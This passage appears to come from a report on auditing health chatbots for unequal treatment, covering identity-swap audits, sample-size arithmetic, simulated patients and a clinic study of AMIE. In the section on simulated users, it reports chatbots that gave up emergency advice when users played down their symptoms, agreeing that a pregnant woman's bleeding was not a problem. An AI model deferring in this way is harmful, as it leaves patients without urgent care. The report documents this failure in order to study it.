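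**The noise floor** is the flip rate, or share of answer pairs that differ, when the prompt stays the same. Models generate text partly at random, so an auditor has to run the same prompt several times to measure it. When the cases stated race and sex, Gemma 3's answers about a strong opioid differed in 17.9% of pairs from identical prompts. Changing the patient's identity raised the flip rate only to 19.3%, which would look like serious bias without the 17.9% for comparison.

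The noise floor varies widely between models. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an earlier audit of gender in emergency triage by Young and Matthews, found that swapping the patient's gender changed the urgency level in 9.9% to 43.8% of cases, depending on the model. It set 5% as the threshold for chance variation. Later measurements that Young and Matthews cite found noise floors of 2.5% to 23.7% across six models. A flip rate of 9.9% could therefore be mostly noise in a model with a high floor, though 43.8% is hard to explain that way.

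A flip rate can also miss bias. Suppose a model sends White patients to hospital in 50% of runs and Black patients in 60%. Two runs for White patients will disagree half the time, and so will a run for a White patient and one for a Black patient (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6). The flip rate is therefore no higher than random variation between runs would produce, despite a gap of 10 percentage points.

**The paired comparison** catches this because it keeps the direction of each change. The auditor subtracts the answer for the reference patient, here a White man, from the answer for another identity in the same case. Where possible, both runs use the same seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices, so that less of the difference comes from chance. The auditor then averages the differences within each case and across cases. The number of cases matters more than the number of answers, because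 an auditor who asks about the same six patients a thousand times learns little about how the model answers for other patients.

For triage, the auditor should also measure under-triage and over-triage separately, as Aljohani and colleagues do in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026). A model that under-triages one patient and over-triages another gives both of them bad advice, but its average error can be zero.

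**The equivalence margin** is the largest difference the auditor treats as unimportant. Young and Matthews used 1 point on a pain scale of 0 to 10, half the change that patients typically notice as meaningful. The auditor calculates a range of plausible values for the true difference. The two groups count as equivalent if the whole range lies within the margin, and they differ enough to matter if the whole range lies outside it. If the range crosses the margin, the result is inconclusive.

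In *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, Gillani and Baig (2026) asked seven models to choose between invented doctors, and set a margin of 1.5 percentage points in advance. The models chose doctors with women's names 2.5 points more often, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 3.2, so the difference was outside the margin. The models mentioned gender or ethnicity in at most 0.03% of their stated reasons, which is another sign that a model's own explanation can't replace an audit.

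### What the main audits found

The largest audit found that every model's answers varied with the patient's social label. *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models on 500 emergency cases written by AI. Each case appeared once without a social label and 23 times with one, such as "Black", "high-income" or "unhoused". The models answered four questions about each version, producing 432,000 answers. The study published in April 2025 expanded this to 1,000 cases and more than 1.7 million answers, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*.

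In the 2024 version, the differences were largest when the models decided whether a patient needed a mental health assessment. GPT-4o was 73% more likely to recommend one for a patient labeled as unhoused than for the same patient without a label. Models were also more likely to suggest advanced scans for high-income patients and no further tests for low-income ones. This breaks the rule, because being poor is not a medical reason for fewer tests, and a patient who worries about the cost of a scan can say so.

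Differences in urgency were much smaller. Across all nine models, labels such as "Black" and "unhoused" raised the chance of an urgent rating by 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points. Omar and colleagues ran each version once and describe no correction for the number of comparisons. With 23 labels, four questions and nine models, about 41 of the 828 comparisons could look significant by chance. The mental health differences are too large to explain this way, but some of the smaller ones may not be real.

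The first independent test of ChatGPT's health feature found no significant effect of race or sex. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) used 60 cases after three physicians had agreed on how urgent each one was. They varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced a barrier to care such as a lack of transport or insurance, and whether friends or relatives had played down the symptoms. The system under-triaged 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of White patients. The true under-triage rate for Black patients could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 points lower than the rate for White patients to 14 points higher.

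These percentages match 19 and 16 answers out of 112, a gap of three answers. One case could account for the whole gap. The system under-triaged a patient with diabetes and dangerously acidic blood in four of eight answers if he was Black and in one of eight if he was White.

Other details had clearer effects. Reassurance from friends or relatives increased the share of changed answers from 3.3% to 13.3% in cases where doctors could reasonably choose either of two levels. A link to a crisis line appeared in all 16 answers when a patient said he had thought about taking a lot of pills, but in none when the researchers added normal laboratory results.

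The system also under-triaged 52% of the clear emergencies, so treating patients alike would not have made its advice safe. But those emergencies covered only two illnesses, and most of the errors involved one asthma attack. In an extra test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke, it made no such errors.

Young and Matthews' pain audit came closest to showing that patients were treated equally. None of its 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction across the whole study, and every difference in rated pain was within the 1-point margin. The largest difference on the Q-Pain cases was 0.17 points. The evidence for equal treatment is weaker for opioids. In nine of 238 comparisons on the Q-Pain cases, the audit could not rule out a gap of more than 10 percentage points in how often models offered an opioid. The first part of the study had only six cases, so it could not rule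 out gaps of about 20 percentage points.

Recommendations varied far more between models than between patients. For the same White man, one model recommended the high opioid dose in 6% of answers and another in 93%. A patient's treatment could therefore depend heavily on which model her clinic uses. If clinics in poorer areas used different models from clinics in richer ones, patients could get unequal care even if every model passed its own audit.

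The fourth study compared the models' choices with what later happened to real patients. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes how researchers paired emergency patients who had seemed about equally ill on arrival. They then asked three open models which patient was more likely to get worse and should go first. Given only neutral medical information, the models did well above chance.

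*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports that mentioning frequent emergency visits in a patient's record made models wrongly switch to the other, safer patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons. Mentioning a psychiatric history did so in up to 9.5%. Adding race, language or insurance had no consistent harmful effect. Stigmatising wording was more harmful than neutral wording in every comparison, by 1.4 to 7.1 points.

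However, the medical facts changed along with the wording. One neutral phrase was "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy", while its stigmatising counterpart described someone who had injected heroin that day. Recent heroin use brings risks of overdose and infection, so if anything it should have raised the patient's priority. The result is still worrying, but it doesn't show how much harm came from the tone alone.

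### Why the results disagree

| Audit | How it judged the advice | Result for race | Details with larger effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar and colleagues | Against the same case with no label | Slightly more urgent for Black patients | Homelessness, on mental health assessments |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | Against physicians' chosen urgency | No significant difference, wide range | Reassurance from friends or relatives |
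| Young and Matthews | Against the same case with a White man | No difference after correction across the study | Choice of model |
| UT Southwestern | Against which patient later got worse | No consistent harmful shift | Frequent visits, psychiatric history |

Changes in the models may be part of the explanation. GPT-2 and GPT-3 recommended different pain treatment by race and gender on the Q-Pain cases, while the newer models mostly did not. But newer models can still treat patients unequally, as Wong's headache case shows. None of these four audits tested GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

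How the models learn a patient's identity also affects their advice. In the pain audit, six differences within a single model remained statistically significant after correction. In all six, Black patients received higher pain ratings or more opioids, and the case stated their race. For example, when DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned before answering, it offered opioids to Black men 10 percentage points more often than to White men. The tendency was weaker when only a name suggested the patient's race.

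Other audits that state the patient's race have had results in the same direction. SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026) describes an October 2026 experiment in which teams of models assessed emergency patients. Adding the word "Black" made the decision more urgent in 57 of 60 runs and never made it less urgent. Young and Matthews suggest that models have learned to take extra care when a prompt states a patient's race, though they did not test this. If they are right, audits that state race may partly measure a reaction that seldom occurs in real conversations, since few patients begin by stating their race. The reaction could still occur when a chatbot saves a patient's race in its memory or reads it in a medical record.

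These shifts make the advice to Black patients more urgent, whereas human doctors have undertreated Black patients' pain. But more urgent advice isn't always better, because a patient who goes to an emergency department unnecessarily spends money and hours waiting. Without a correct answer for each case, auditors can't tell whether a model's advice is too urgent for Black patients or not urgent enough for everyone else.

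Social details can affect advice even when the label "Black" does not. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) tested 32 such details, each in a favourable and an unfavourable version, and reported discriminatory triage. This finding and the effects of homelessness, psychiatric history and frequent visits suggest that an audit limited to race and sex will miss some of the largest differences. A chatbot is likely to encounter these details because patients mention them when describing their lives and medical records contain many of them.

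A patient's identity seems most able to influence an answer when the medical facts leave it open. In the pain audit, differences between the Q-Pain cases explained 79–99% of the variation in pain ratings, leaving little for identity to explain. Whether to suggest a mental health assessment for someone with an injured ankle is more a matter of judgement. Ramaswamy's results fit this explanation, since reassurance from friends or relatives had a significant effect only where more than one level of urgency was acceptable.

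Averages can also hide changes in individual cases. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested three Chinese models on 19 cases, running each version 25 times. Changing the patient's sex, ethnicity, education, income or insurance altered how highly the models ranked the experts' preferred diagnosis in 11 cases, but not consistently in favour of any group. The average effect across all 19 cases could therefore be near zero even though these details changed the rankings in many of them. However, the models consistently referred uninsured, poor and ethnic-minority patients to other hospitals more often.

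### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equal

Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that their test was too small to settle whether race affects triage. A standard formula gives the number of cases needed in each group to detect a difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists, known as 80% power. For under-triage rates of 17.0% and 14.3%:

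n = 7.84 × (0.141 + 0.123) ÷ 0.027² ≈ 2,800

The test would therefore have needed about 2,800 separate cases in each group, but it seems to have had only 112 answers in each. With 112, it would have had 80% power only if the rate for Black patients had been about 30%, twice the rate for White patients. A difference of 2.7 points is still worth detecting, because among 100,000 Black patients with urgent problems, the system would tell 2,700 more to wait too long.

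Pairing can greatly reduce the number of cases required, because it removes differences between illnesses from the comparison. If the advice for the two versions of a patient differed in, say, 8% of cases, about 850 pairs, each from a different case, would be enough to detect the same gap. The 112 answers appear to come from only 14 cases, and running those cases more often would not show how the system handles other illnesses.

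Large samples reveal small differences. *EQUITRIAGE* cites a study of more than 150,000 emergency admissions in Bordeaux, in which a model rated the same patients as less urgent about 2.1% more often when the record described them as female. A test the size of Ramaswamy's would probably have missed this difference.

Before claiming that a system treats two groups equally, a developer should choose the largest difference that would still count as equal, then collect enough cases to test for it. This margin should be narrow for under-triage, where a system rates a case as less urgent than it is. A margin of ten percentage points may be tolerable for a choice between two reasonable painkillers, but in triage it would let a system count as equal while missing 20% of emergencies in one group and 10% in another.

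### Testing for changes that should happen

All these audits treat a change in advice after an identity swap as a possible fault. A system that ignored every personal detail would do very well on them but could recommend ibuprofen to a woman in late pregnancy. Testing the whole rule requires a second set of paired cases in which the advice should change.

| What changes in the case | What should happen to the advice |
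|---|---|
| The patient's name, or a race with no medical bearing on the case | It stays the same |
| A late pregnancy, in a patient with headache and blurred vision | It becomes more urgent, and the safe medicines change |
| The patient has no transport | The deadline stays the same, and the way of getting there changes |
| The patient prefers a visit to a video call, and both are safe | The system offers the visit |
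| A neutral phrase becomes a scornful one for the same fact | It stays the same |

Clinicians would have to agree on the right answers before the test. They should also look for cases that only seem to belong in the first row. For instance, Ramaswamy's asthma patient had a blood oxygen reading of 93–94%. Because oximeters make errors on darker skin, some extra caution could be justified when he was described as Black. But if a system had treated him as more urgent in that version, an ordinary identity-swap audit would have counted the difference against it.

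The auditor should report unwanted changes and missing changes separately. If the auditor combined them into one score, a system that wrongly ignores pregnancy could offset that error by correctly ignoring race.

The ChatGPT Health test could check only half of the third row. Barriers such as transport and insurance had no significant effect on urgency, as the rule requires, though the plausible ranges were again wide. But the system had to choose one of four levels of urgency, so the test could not show whether it would have changed the plan. It would have received full marks for telling Linh to go to the emergency department, even if it said nothing about how to get there.

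## Testing with simulated patients

Identity-swap audits start from a complete case. A conversation is harder to test because what Linh says next depends on what the system just asked her. If it misreads her first message, it may ask a question for which a fixed test has no prepared answer.

Small misunderstandings also add up. Suppose a system correctly understands 98% of Carol's answers and 95% of Linh's, a gap of only 3 points. The chance that it understands ten answers in a row is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, for Carol and 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, for Linh. This assumes the mistakes are independent and nobody corrects them. A later answer may expose an earlier mistake, but a system that has wrongly settled on a strained muscle may stop asking about the heart.

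Testing a whole conversation requires someone to answer the system's questions. Actors can do this but are slow and expensive. Many researchers now use simulated patients, which are language models that each play a patient with a set illness and manner of speaking. AMIE was trained with such patients, while the studies below use them to find faults in a system.

### Building a simulated patient

Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI*, built each patient from a medical profile, a manner of speaking and a pattern of behaviour. The medical profiles came from the records of 58,446 people with major depression in All of Us, a large US research program. A program started with an age and a sex, then added diagnoses, medicines and procedures one at a time. Before adding a new feature v, it compared v with each feature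 s already in the profile:

RR(s, v) = P(response to the antidepressant | s and v) ÷ P(response | s)

It kept v if every ratio was above 0.67 and no higher than 7. This was meant to select independent features, which would have ratios near 1, but the upper limit was too loose and the average ratio was 2.64. The finished profiles contained about eight features each, compared with about 99 in a typical All of Us record, so the simulated patients had much simpler histories than real ones.

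The simulated patient's way of speaking could reflect depression, anxiety about illness, or a limited, functional or proficient level of health literacy. The patient could also be cooperative, distracted or combative. A distracted patient might start answering a question about tablets and drift into a story about the dog.

For each question, the language model picked the relevant facts from a numbered list, reworded them to suit the patient and wrote a reply. "Individual Psychotherapy", for example, became "talked to someone". The researchers removed the numbers before passing on the reply, so the system under test had to work out the facts from the words alone.

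A simulator also has to control what the patient leaves out. *Patients With Personality* (Schlager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two simulated patients with chest pain. When asked what brings them in, the first describes how severe the pain is and lists two other illnesses, two medicines and a father's fatal heart attack. The second says, "My chest hurts!" and mentions the father's heart problem only when asked about the family. A chatbot that asks poor questions would do well with the first patient but badly with the second, who is more like Linh.

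Other simulators control disclosure in different ways. The patient in *TeleMedBench* (2026) raises at most one new topic per turn. *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) adds vagueness about symptoms as a separate trait, because a patient can be fluent and have a good memory but still describe a pain too loosely to be useful. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) doesn't let patients fill gaps in their records, so a patient whose record doesn't mention allergies can't claim to have none.

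### The antidepressant decision aid

Shawon and colleagues used their simulator to test a chatbot that interviews people with depression and recommends an antidepressant. After each answer, the chatbot searches a medical vocabulary for matching terms, and a language model picks the best one. Only that term goes into the calculation behind the recommendation. If the model picks the wrong medicine for "my morning pill", the calculation omits the right one, even if it was second on the list of matches.

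The researchers ran 500 conversations. In 300 of them, cooperative simulated patients presented each of 60 medical profiles in all five ways of speaking.

| Manner of speaking | Example from Shawon and colleagues | Right concept ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Limited health literacy | "Uh, just my morning pill you know, the one for my nerves." | 47.6% |
| Functional health literacy | "I take Prozac every morning." | 69.6% |
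| Proficient health literacy | "I'm on fluoxetine, 20 milligrams daily." | 81.9% |
| Depression | "Barely sleeping. My head won't shut off." | 62.0% |
| Anxiety about illness | "what if it's heart failure even though the test was normal?" | 63.7% |

The chatbot thus failed to rank the right concept first almost three times as often for patients with limited literacy as for proficient ones. Its recommendations were also worse for patients with limited literacy, scoring 0.48 instead of 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong and missed recommendations. An antidepressant usually takes six to twelve weeks to show whether it works, so a patient could lose months on the wrong one if the chatbot misunderstands a sentence.

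Across all the conversations, the right concept ranked first 65.9% of the time and was among the top 20 candidates 80.2%. Many errors therefore happened in the final choice among candidates, and the chatbot might have avoided them by asking a question such as "Is that the fluoxetine?" Shawon and colleagues suggest such clarifying questions but did not test them.

The 34-point gap probably overstates the difference between real patients. The simulator started from coded medical terms, and its proficient patients repeated many of them. The chatbot then searched a vocabulary of the same terms. Few real patients, even well-educated ones, describe their health in the language of a medical record. The 22-point gap between limited and functional literacy is more informative, because more real patients talk like the simulated patients in those two groups.

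The test used GPT-4.1 both to simulate the patient and to run the chatbot. A model may interpret its own slang more accurately than a real patient's, which would make the chatbot look better than it is. Shawon and colleagues recommend repeating part of the test with a different model as the patient.

The simulated patients were not always reliable either. Claude Opus 4.6 judged 96.6% of the medical facts they expressed to be accurate. But when the researchers planted subtle errors, such as "prehypertension" for "hypertension", the judge and two human annotators did not agree well on which facts were wrong, so subtle errors could have gone unnoticed. For distracted patients, 10% of the medical content had no basis in the profile. The chatbot recorded 151 concepts that were not in the patients' profiles, more than half of them medicines, and the simulator may have invented some of these.

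This simulator can't detect one possible source of unfairness. The chatbot learned which drugs work from All of Us records, where a patient counted as responding if she stayed on a drug for at least ten weeks without switching or adding another. A patient who stopped sooner because she couldn't afford the refill would count as a failure of the drug. The chatbot's recommendations could therefore reflect which patients could afford to stay on a drug, even if it correctly interpreted everything the simulated patients said.

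### Patients modelled on real users

Shawon and colleagues based how their simulated patients speak on published research. In *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence*, Matos, Buege and colleagues (2026) started from 2,053 real conversations between patients and a chatbot, and found that people varied widely in how they communicated and expressed emotion. Their simulator controls medical content, emotional state, conversational strategy and style separately, so a frightened patient can be talkative or terse.

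Fifteen people tried to tell the simulated conversations from real ones and were right 55% of the time, little better than guessing. The researchers then used five patient personas to test four language models on 1,164 cases that clinicians had graded for urgency. Communication style significantly changed the models' triage. This finding is a more direct warning than the antidepressant study's because it concerns how soon a patient gets care and the simulator drew on real conversations. Most of the researchers work at Verily, a health company that has its own chatbot.

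*SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) tested three WhatsApp chatbots with simulated users modelled on each chatbot's real users. One chatbot screens people in India for a breathing programme, one helps teachers and parents in South Africa notice hearing loss, and one coaches women in Kenya with or at risk of diabetes. Local experts who ran the chatbots compared the simulated users with samples of past conversations and asked for changes until they found the simulated users representative.

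This produced details that a researcher elsewhere would be unlikely to invent. Some simulated users in India wrote Hindi in Latin letters, misspelled a local brand of paracetamol, or knew their long-term medicines only by colour and shape. Others used the term "jee-ghabrana", which literally means nausea but can also mean feeling generally unwell. In Kenya, some could eat only what their work canteen served, and others could not afford insulin. Mittal and colleagues also had to specify when simulated users would push back, because they are otherwise unrealistically cooperative.

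The chatbots recognised emergencies in the first few turns but withdrew their advice when the user pushed back, playing down the symptoms without adding any medical facts. One agreed with a pregnant woman that her vaginal bleeding was "not a problem" because it had followed intercourse. Another told a mother that her child could wait until morning, even though the child had an ear infection and had developed a bad headache and sensitivity to light, which can be signs of meningitis. This dangerous fault appeared with both Google's medical model, MedGemma, and the general-purpose models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

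The chatbot would have received full marks if the test had scored only its first warning. The fault is also likely to harm some groups more than others. Mittal and colleagues point out that people may play down symptoms because they can't afford care or would lose a day's pay. A chatbot that gives in to them would give poorer patients less urgent advice, even without knowing their income. It would also break the rule that a patient's circumstances may change the plan but not the deadline. Under that rule, the chatbot should have helped the mother find a way to reach a hospital that night.

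These examples show that the fault occurs, but not how often. Everyone involved had a commercial or professional interest in the work, because the two lead authors' company sells this kind of testing and the others work for the organisations behind the chatbots or for the platform that hosts them. But the chatbots' developers had little to gain from exaggerating faults in their own products, and readers can judge from the quoted replies that the advice was unsafe.

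### Scoring a whole conversation

*MEDPI* (Fajardo, Proniakin and colleagues, 2026) evaluates medical conversations in unusual detail. It tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, in 7,097 conversations with 366 simulated patients. Each patient has memories taken from an invented medical record, and a separate model updates the strength of 27 emotions after every message from the AI doctor. These help determine what the patient tells the doctor or withholds.

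Language models then score each conversation on up to 105 dimensions, from 1 (clearly deficient) to 4 (exemplary). The scale has no midpoint, so the models can't give a neutral score. For each group of dimensions, one model writes an imaginary committee discussion of the evidence for and against the doctor, and another assigns scores based on that discussion.

Some categories, such as adaptive dialogue and contextual awareness, relate to personalisation, and a judge could mark down openly prejudiced remarks in the ethical practice category. Separate scores are useful because a model can have strong medical knowledge and still adapt badly to the patient. GPT-5, for example, led on most clinical measures but not on communication skills.

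Like AMIE's critic, these judges assess one patient at a time, so their scores alone can't show unequal treatment. The patients in *MEDPI* have a recorded race, education and social position, so a researcher could compare average scores between groups. But each patient has a different medical record, so differences in illness could explain a gap. A fairer comparison would use several patients with the same record. *PersonaChatBench* does this for ways of speaking, pairing each of 200 cases with five personas and a neutral version.

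The AI judges would need the same scrutiny as the doctors. A language model that scores fluent conversations higher might underrate good consultations with patients who write poorly. Fajardo and colleagues designed *MEDPI* so that human experts can check samples of the scores or replace the AI judges. Those samples should include enough patients from each group to show whether the judges are equally accurate for all of them.

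### When simulated patients become caricatures

*AI Patient Simulators Train Doctors on Biased Stereotypes* (Yesil, 2026) describes a September 2026 preprint that tested simulated patients themselves for bias. The researchers ran 4,320 conversations about whether a patient should take medicine to prevent HIV. They varied six demographic factors in 216 combinations, which works out to 20 conversations per combination.

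Anal sex appeared in the cases of 100% of simulated gay men, 83% of bisexual men and 3% of heterosexual men. Real groups also differ in their sexual behaviour, but the 100% figure is a caricature because it leaves no gay man without this risk. Education also predicted more than half of the variation in the social position the model gave each patient, which would leave few poor graduates or rich people with little schooling.

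Simulated patients based on stereotypes would be a poor test of fairness. A chatbot that asked about HIV risk only when a man said he was gay would do very well with them, because both would rely on the same stereotype. With real patients, it would miss heterosexual men at risk and bother gay men who were not at risk.

The model wrote women as heavier drinkers in the case scripts but played them as lighter drinkers in conversation, so the two biases cancelled out. To detect such biases, a developer has to check the scripts and the conversations separately. The audit covers only one medical question, and another might produce different stereotypes.

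A larger comparison with survey data suggests that simulated patients can misrepresent whole populations. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) had four models answer mental health questionnaires as members of 120 demographic groups, giving 28,800 responses. In every group with comparable data from a national US survey, the simulated people's depression scores were too high, by 2.8 to 5.5 points on a scale from 0 to 24. But *The Average Patient* (2026) notes that an earlier result from the same study, that simulated answers varied too little, has since been withdrawn. The evidence that simulated patients exaggerate illness is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are too uniform.

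This limits what the 55% result from Matos and colleagues can show. Each simulated conversation could be believable on its own even if the simulator produced too many anxious patients or made every poor patient confused. To find such errors, researchers have to compare groups of simulated patients with groups of real ones.

Developers can avoid part of the problem by specifying the behaviour that matters for the test. A model told only to play "a 58-year-old Vietnamese woman with little English" would have to fill in the rest, and might make her deferential and fond of herbal remedies. The developer could instead have her write short messages, mention the stairs only if asked what brings on the pain, and say yes when she hasn't understood. The developer should then give Carol the same behaviour in some conversations and make Linh talkative and confident in others, to separate the effect of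 who the patient is from the effect of how she talks.

### Patients who never say "I don't know"

Some researchers also use simulated patients to judge whether an explanation is clear. Jang and colleagues trained their discharge-note chatbot using simulated patients' test scores. This works only if the same things confuse simulated and real patients.

In October 2026, Ma, Zhu and colleagues tested that assumption in *Large Language Models' Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries*. They recruited 99 people online, who each read three of four hospital discharge summaries and answered ten questions per summary. Eight questions covered facts such as the diagnosis and medicines, and two covered how clear or difficult the summary was. Four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered the same questions while playing people of different ages, sexes, ethnic groups and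 levels of education.

On the factual questions, all four models matched the answers of people with a college degree better than those of people without one. The models chose "I don't know" and "Not provided" less often than people did. The match was worst for a summary that was short but full of medical terms. The models predicted people's factual answers more reliably than how clear people would find a text. Asking the models to reason first improved their predictions on some factual questions, but they still did not reproduce the full range of less common human answers.

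A developer who relied on these simulated readers might approve a leaflet that many people can't understand, especially those with less schooling. A chatbot that learned from them could also leave people confused, because it would get little reward for clearing up confusion that the simulated patients never expressed.

The comparison also has weaknesses. The models played someone with a "low education level", but 40 of the 48 people in the corresponding group had finished high school, and 12 of those had attended some college. That vague label may explain part of the mismatch. The participants were also imagining being patients, and only one was 65 or older. The study therefore can't show how well the models imitate an older patient who left school early, for whom a discharge summary may be hardest to follow.

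### What carries over to real patients

A failure in simulation is stronger evidence than a success, since a chatbot may pass only because the simulated patients never sent a message that it would have handled badly. If a chatbot withdraws emergency advice after a message that a real patient might send, its developer should fix the problem, however rare such messages are. A clinician and someone who knows the local users can judge whether the message is realistic.

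Simulated patients are also well suited to comparisons. A developer can run the same patients before and after changing the chatbot, or vary only how the patients speak, to find out what caused a difference. The developer should set aside some patients for testing only and have a different model play them. Otherwise, the chatbot may only get better at talking to one simulator.

Simulation can't show how common a problem is without data on real patients. Suppose the antidepressant results held for actual patients, and a clinic saw only people with limited or proficient literacy. The right concept would come first 75% of the time if a fifth of the patients had limited literacy, but only 61% of the time if three fifths did. The clinic has to find out what share of its own patients have limited literacy.

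Even a good simulator can change how the interviewer performs. In *Medical Interview Performance Using an AI-Based Standardized Patient*, Yanagita and Uehara (2026) had 48 Japanese medical students interview both a human playing a patient and a text-based patient run by GPT-4o. Specialists scored the students higher on average with the human (23.9 against 22.7), although the students felt more actively engaged when taking a history from the AI. The lack of voice and facial expressions may explain the lower scores with the AI. If so, the result matters more for a system that talks with patients by voice or video than for a text chatbot.

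Other questions have to be studied with real people from the start. A simulated Linh can reveal that a chatbot never asked about the stairs, but not whether the real Linh would trust it enough to mention her money worries, give up after the fourth question, or go to the hospital when it told her to. Bean and colleagues found that participants did much worse with chatbots than the models did alone, and that simulated users did not predict where real people would fail.

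## Designing with patients and measuring results in real use

Real people usually get involved late, to test a system after its developers have chosen the problem, written the questions and defined a good answer. Patients who take part earlier can change those choices.

### What patients can change at each stage

In *Achieving health equity through conversational AI*, Nadarzynski, Knights and colleagues (2024) drew 50 recommendations from 17 guidelines and discussed them with 10 community members and 23 health professionals and industry experts. Six members of the public from ethnic minority communities also reviewed the work over seven meetings. The resulting roadmap has ten stages, from choosing the problem to switching the chatbot off.

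Patients may see a different problem from the one the developers had in mind. A team of heart specialists might want a chatbot that asks better questions about chest pain, while a patient might tell them that the hard part was getting to the hospital at night. Nadarzynski and colleagues recommend naming the health gap at the start and setting a target, such as a 20% rise in attendance among low-income patients. The developers can later check whether the chatbot met that target.

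When a team writes the chatbot's questions, patients can point out wording that would put them off. One Hispanic participant wouldn't mind a chatbot asking for ethnic background among other routine details, but would dislike advice presented as tailored to that background. Another participant liked the idea of a chatbot icon with brown skin or a burka. A developer who consulted only one of them could easily get the design wrong for the other, so it helps to ask enough people to find out where they disagree.

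All this is advice, and Nadarzynski and colleagues leave it to later research to test whether chatbots built this way are fairer.

In 2025, Sayres and colleagues at Google redesigned the layout of their working chatbot because participants had overlooked its questions. The participants exposed this fault, but the researchers had chosen the problem and designed the solution.

### Who judges the answers

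The people who design a rating scale decide which faults a test can find. Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, worked with health equity experts and focus groups of physicians to develop a scale for Med-PaLM 2, a Google medical model from 2023. The scale covers six kinds of bias. An answer can be inaccurate for some groups, leave out their experiences, use stereotypes, ignore causes outside a person's control, accept a prejudiced premise in the question, or withhold information or resources from some groups. For example, an answer about incontinence that mentions only women who have given birth may be factually correct but useless to a man.

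The team also assembled EquityMedQA, seven sets of test questions with 4,619 examples in total. Some came from participatory research, some from the model's earlier failures, and some covered tropical diseases. Health equity experts found bias in 12.6% of Med-PaLM 2's answers to these questions, about four times the 3.0% they found for ordinary health questions, so the measured rate depended on the choice of questions.

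The amount of bias reported also depended on who rated the answers. On a separate mixed set of 240 questions, physicians reported bias in 7.8% of answers and equity experts in 22.0%. On EquityMedQA itself, physicians reported slightly more bias (14.1%) than the equity experts did, so the equity experts were not consistently stricter. A group that reports more bias is not necessarily right. Consumers from many demographic groups also rated the mixed set so that the researchers could compare how people of different backgrounds perceived bias.

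Such disagreements can affect whether a company releases a model. When Pfohl and colleagues compared Med-PaLM 2 with its predecessor on ordinary health questions, physicians rated the new model's answer less biased 2.9% of the time, rated the old model's answer less biased 1.1% of the time, and otherwise saw no difference. For the equity experts, the figures were 19.3% and 2.0%. A company that asked only physicians would have concluded that the two models were about equally biased, and it could miss an increase in bias in the same way.

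Better ratings still can't establish whether patients end up with fairer care, which requires following them through a clinic.

### AMIE in a Boston clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with real patients, after earlier tests with actors. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with urgent care appointments at a Boston teaching hospital's primary care clinic discussed their symptoms with AMIE by text, up to five days before the visit. AMIE, now running on Google's Gemini 2.5 models, took a history and suggested possible diagnoses. The clinician received the transcript before the appointment. A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it. All the patients used AMIE, so there was no comparison group.

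The supervisors stopped none of the conversations but interjected in three, once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care. Of the 98 patients who then attended their appointments, AMIE had listed the final diagnosis for 88 and ranked it first for 55. Physicians who did not know the source of each plan judged AMIE's and the clinicians' plans similarly safe and appropriate, but found the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had an advantage because they could examine the patient and read AMIE's transcript.

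The study was open only to people with a single complaint who

- had English listed as their primary language
- used the clinic's online portal
- had a computer, because a phone was not enough
- did not need emergency care
- had no known pregnancy and no mental health complaint.

Linh would have failed the language criterion and probably the urgency criterion. Of the 114 people who started the study, 14 did not complete it, about half of them because they had technical problems on their side or did not follow the study's procedures. Two others mentioned a pregnancy-related or mental health concern during the conversation that differed from the recorded reason for their visit. A chatbot may therefore have to deal with problems that its developers tried to exclude.

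The participants were 49% White, 26% Black, 8% Hispanic or Latino and 5% Asian. Half were under 50, although people over 60 made up more than half of the clinic's urgent visits. Supervisors noticed that older patients often needed long sessions, partly because they typed slowly. Brodeur and colleagues argue that the participants otherwise largely resembled the clinic's urgent care patients. The figures for race and sex support this, but they don't cover people excluded by the language and computer requirements.

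The paper's main text gives no outcomes by patient group, and the groups were too small to reveal much. If a harmful event occurs in none of n conversations, the highest rate that remains plausible, at the usual 95% level, is:

Upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

That limit is 3% for all 100 conversations, 11% for about 25 Black patients, and 45% for five Asian patients. The absence of safety stops is therefore reassuring about the whole group but provides almost no information about Asian patients.

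The study also shows why developers should ask patients directly. Physicians rated AMIE's empathy and its handling of patients' concerns higher than the patients did, and the patients rated it lower than actors had in earlier studies. Fewer than half of the patients felt that AMIE was honest or would keep their information confidential. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study.

### A chatbot that helps people ask for therapy

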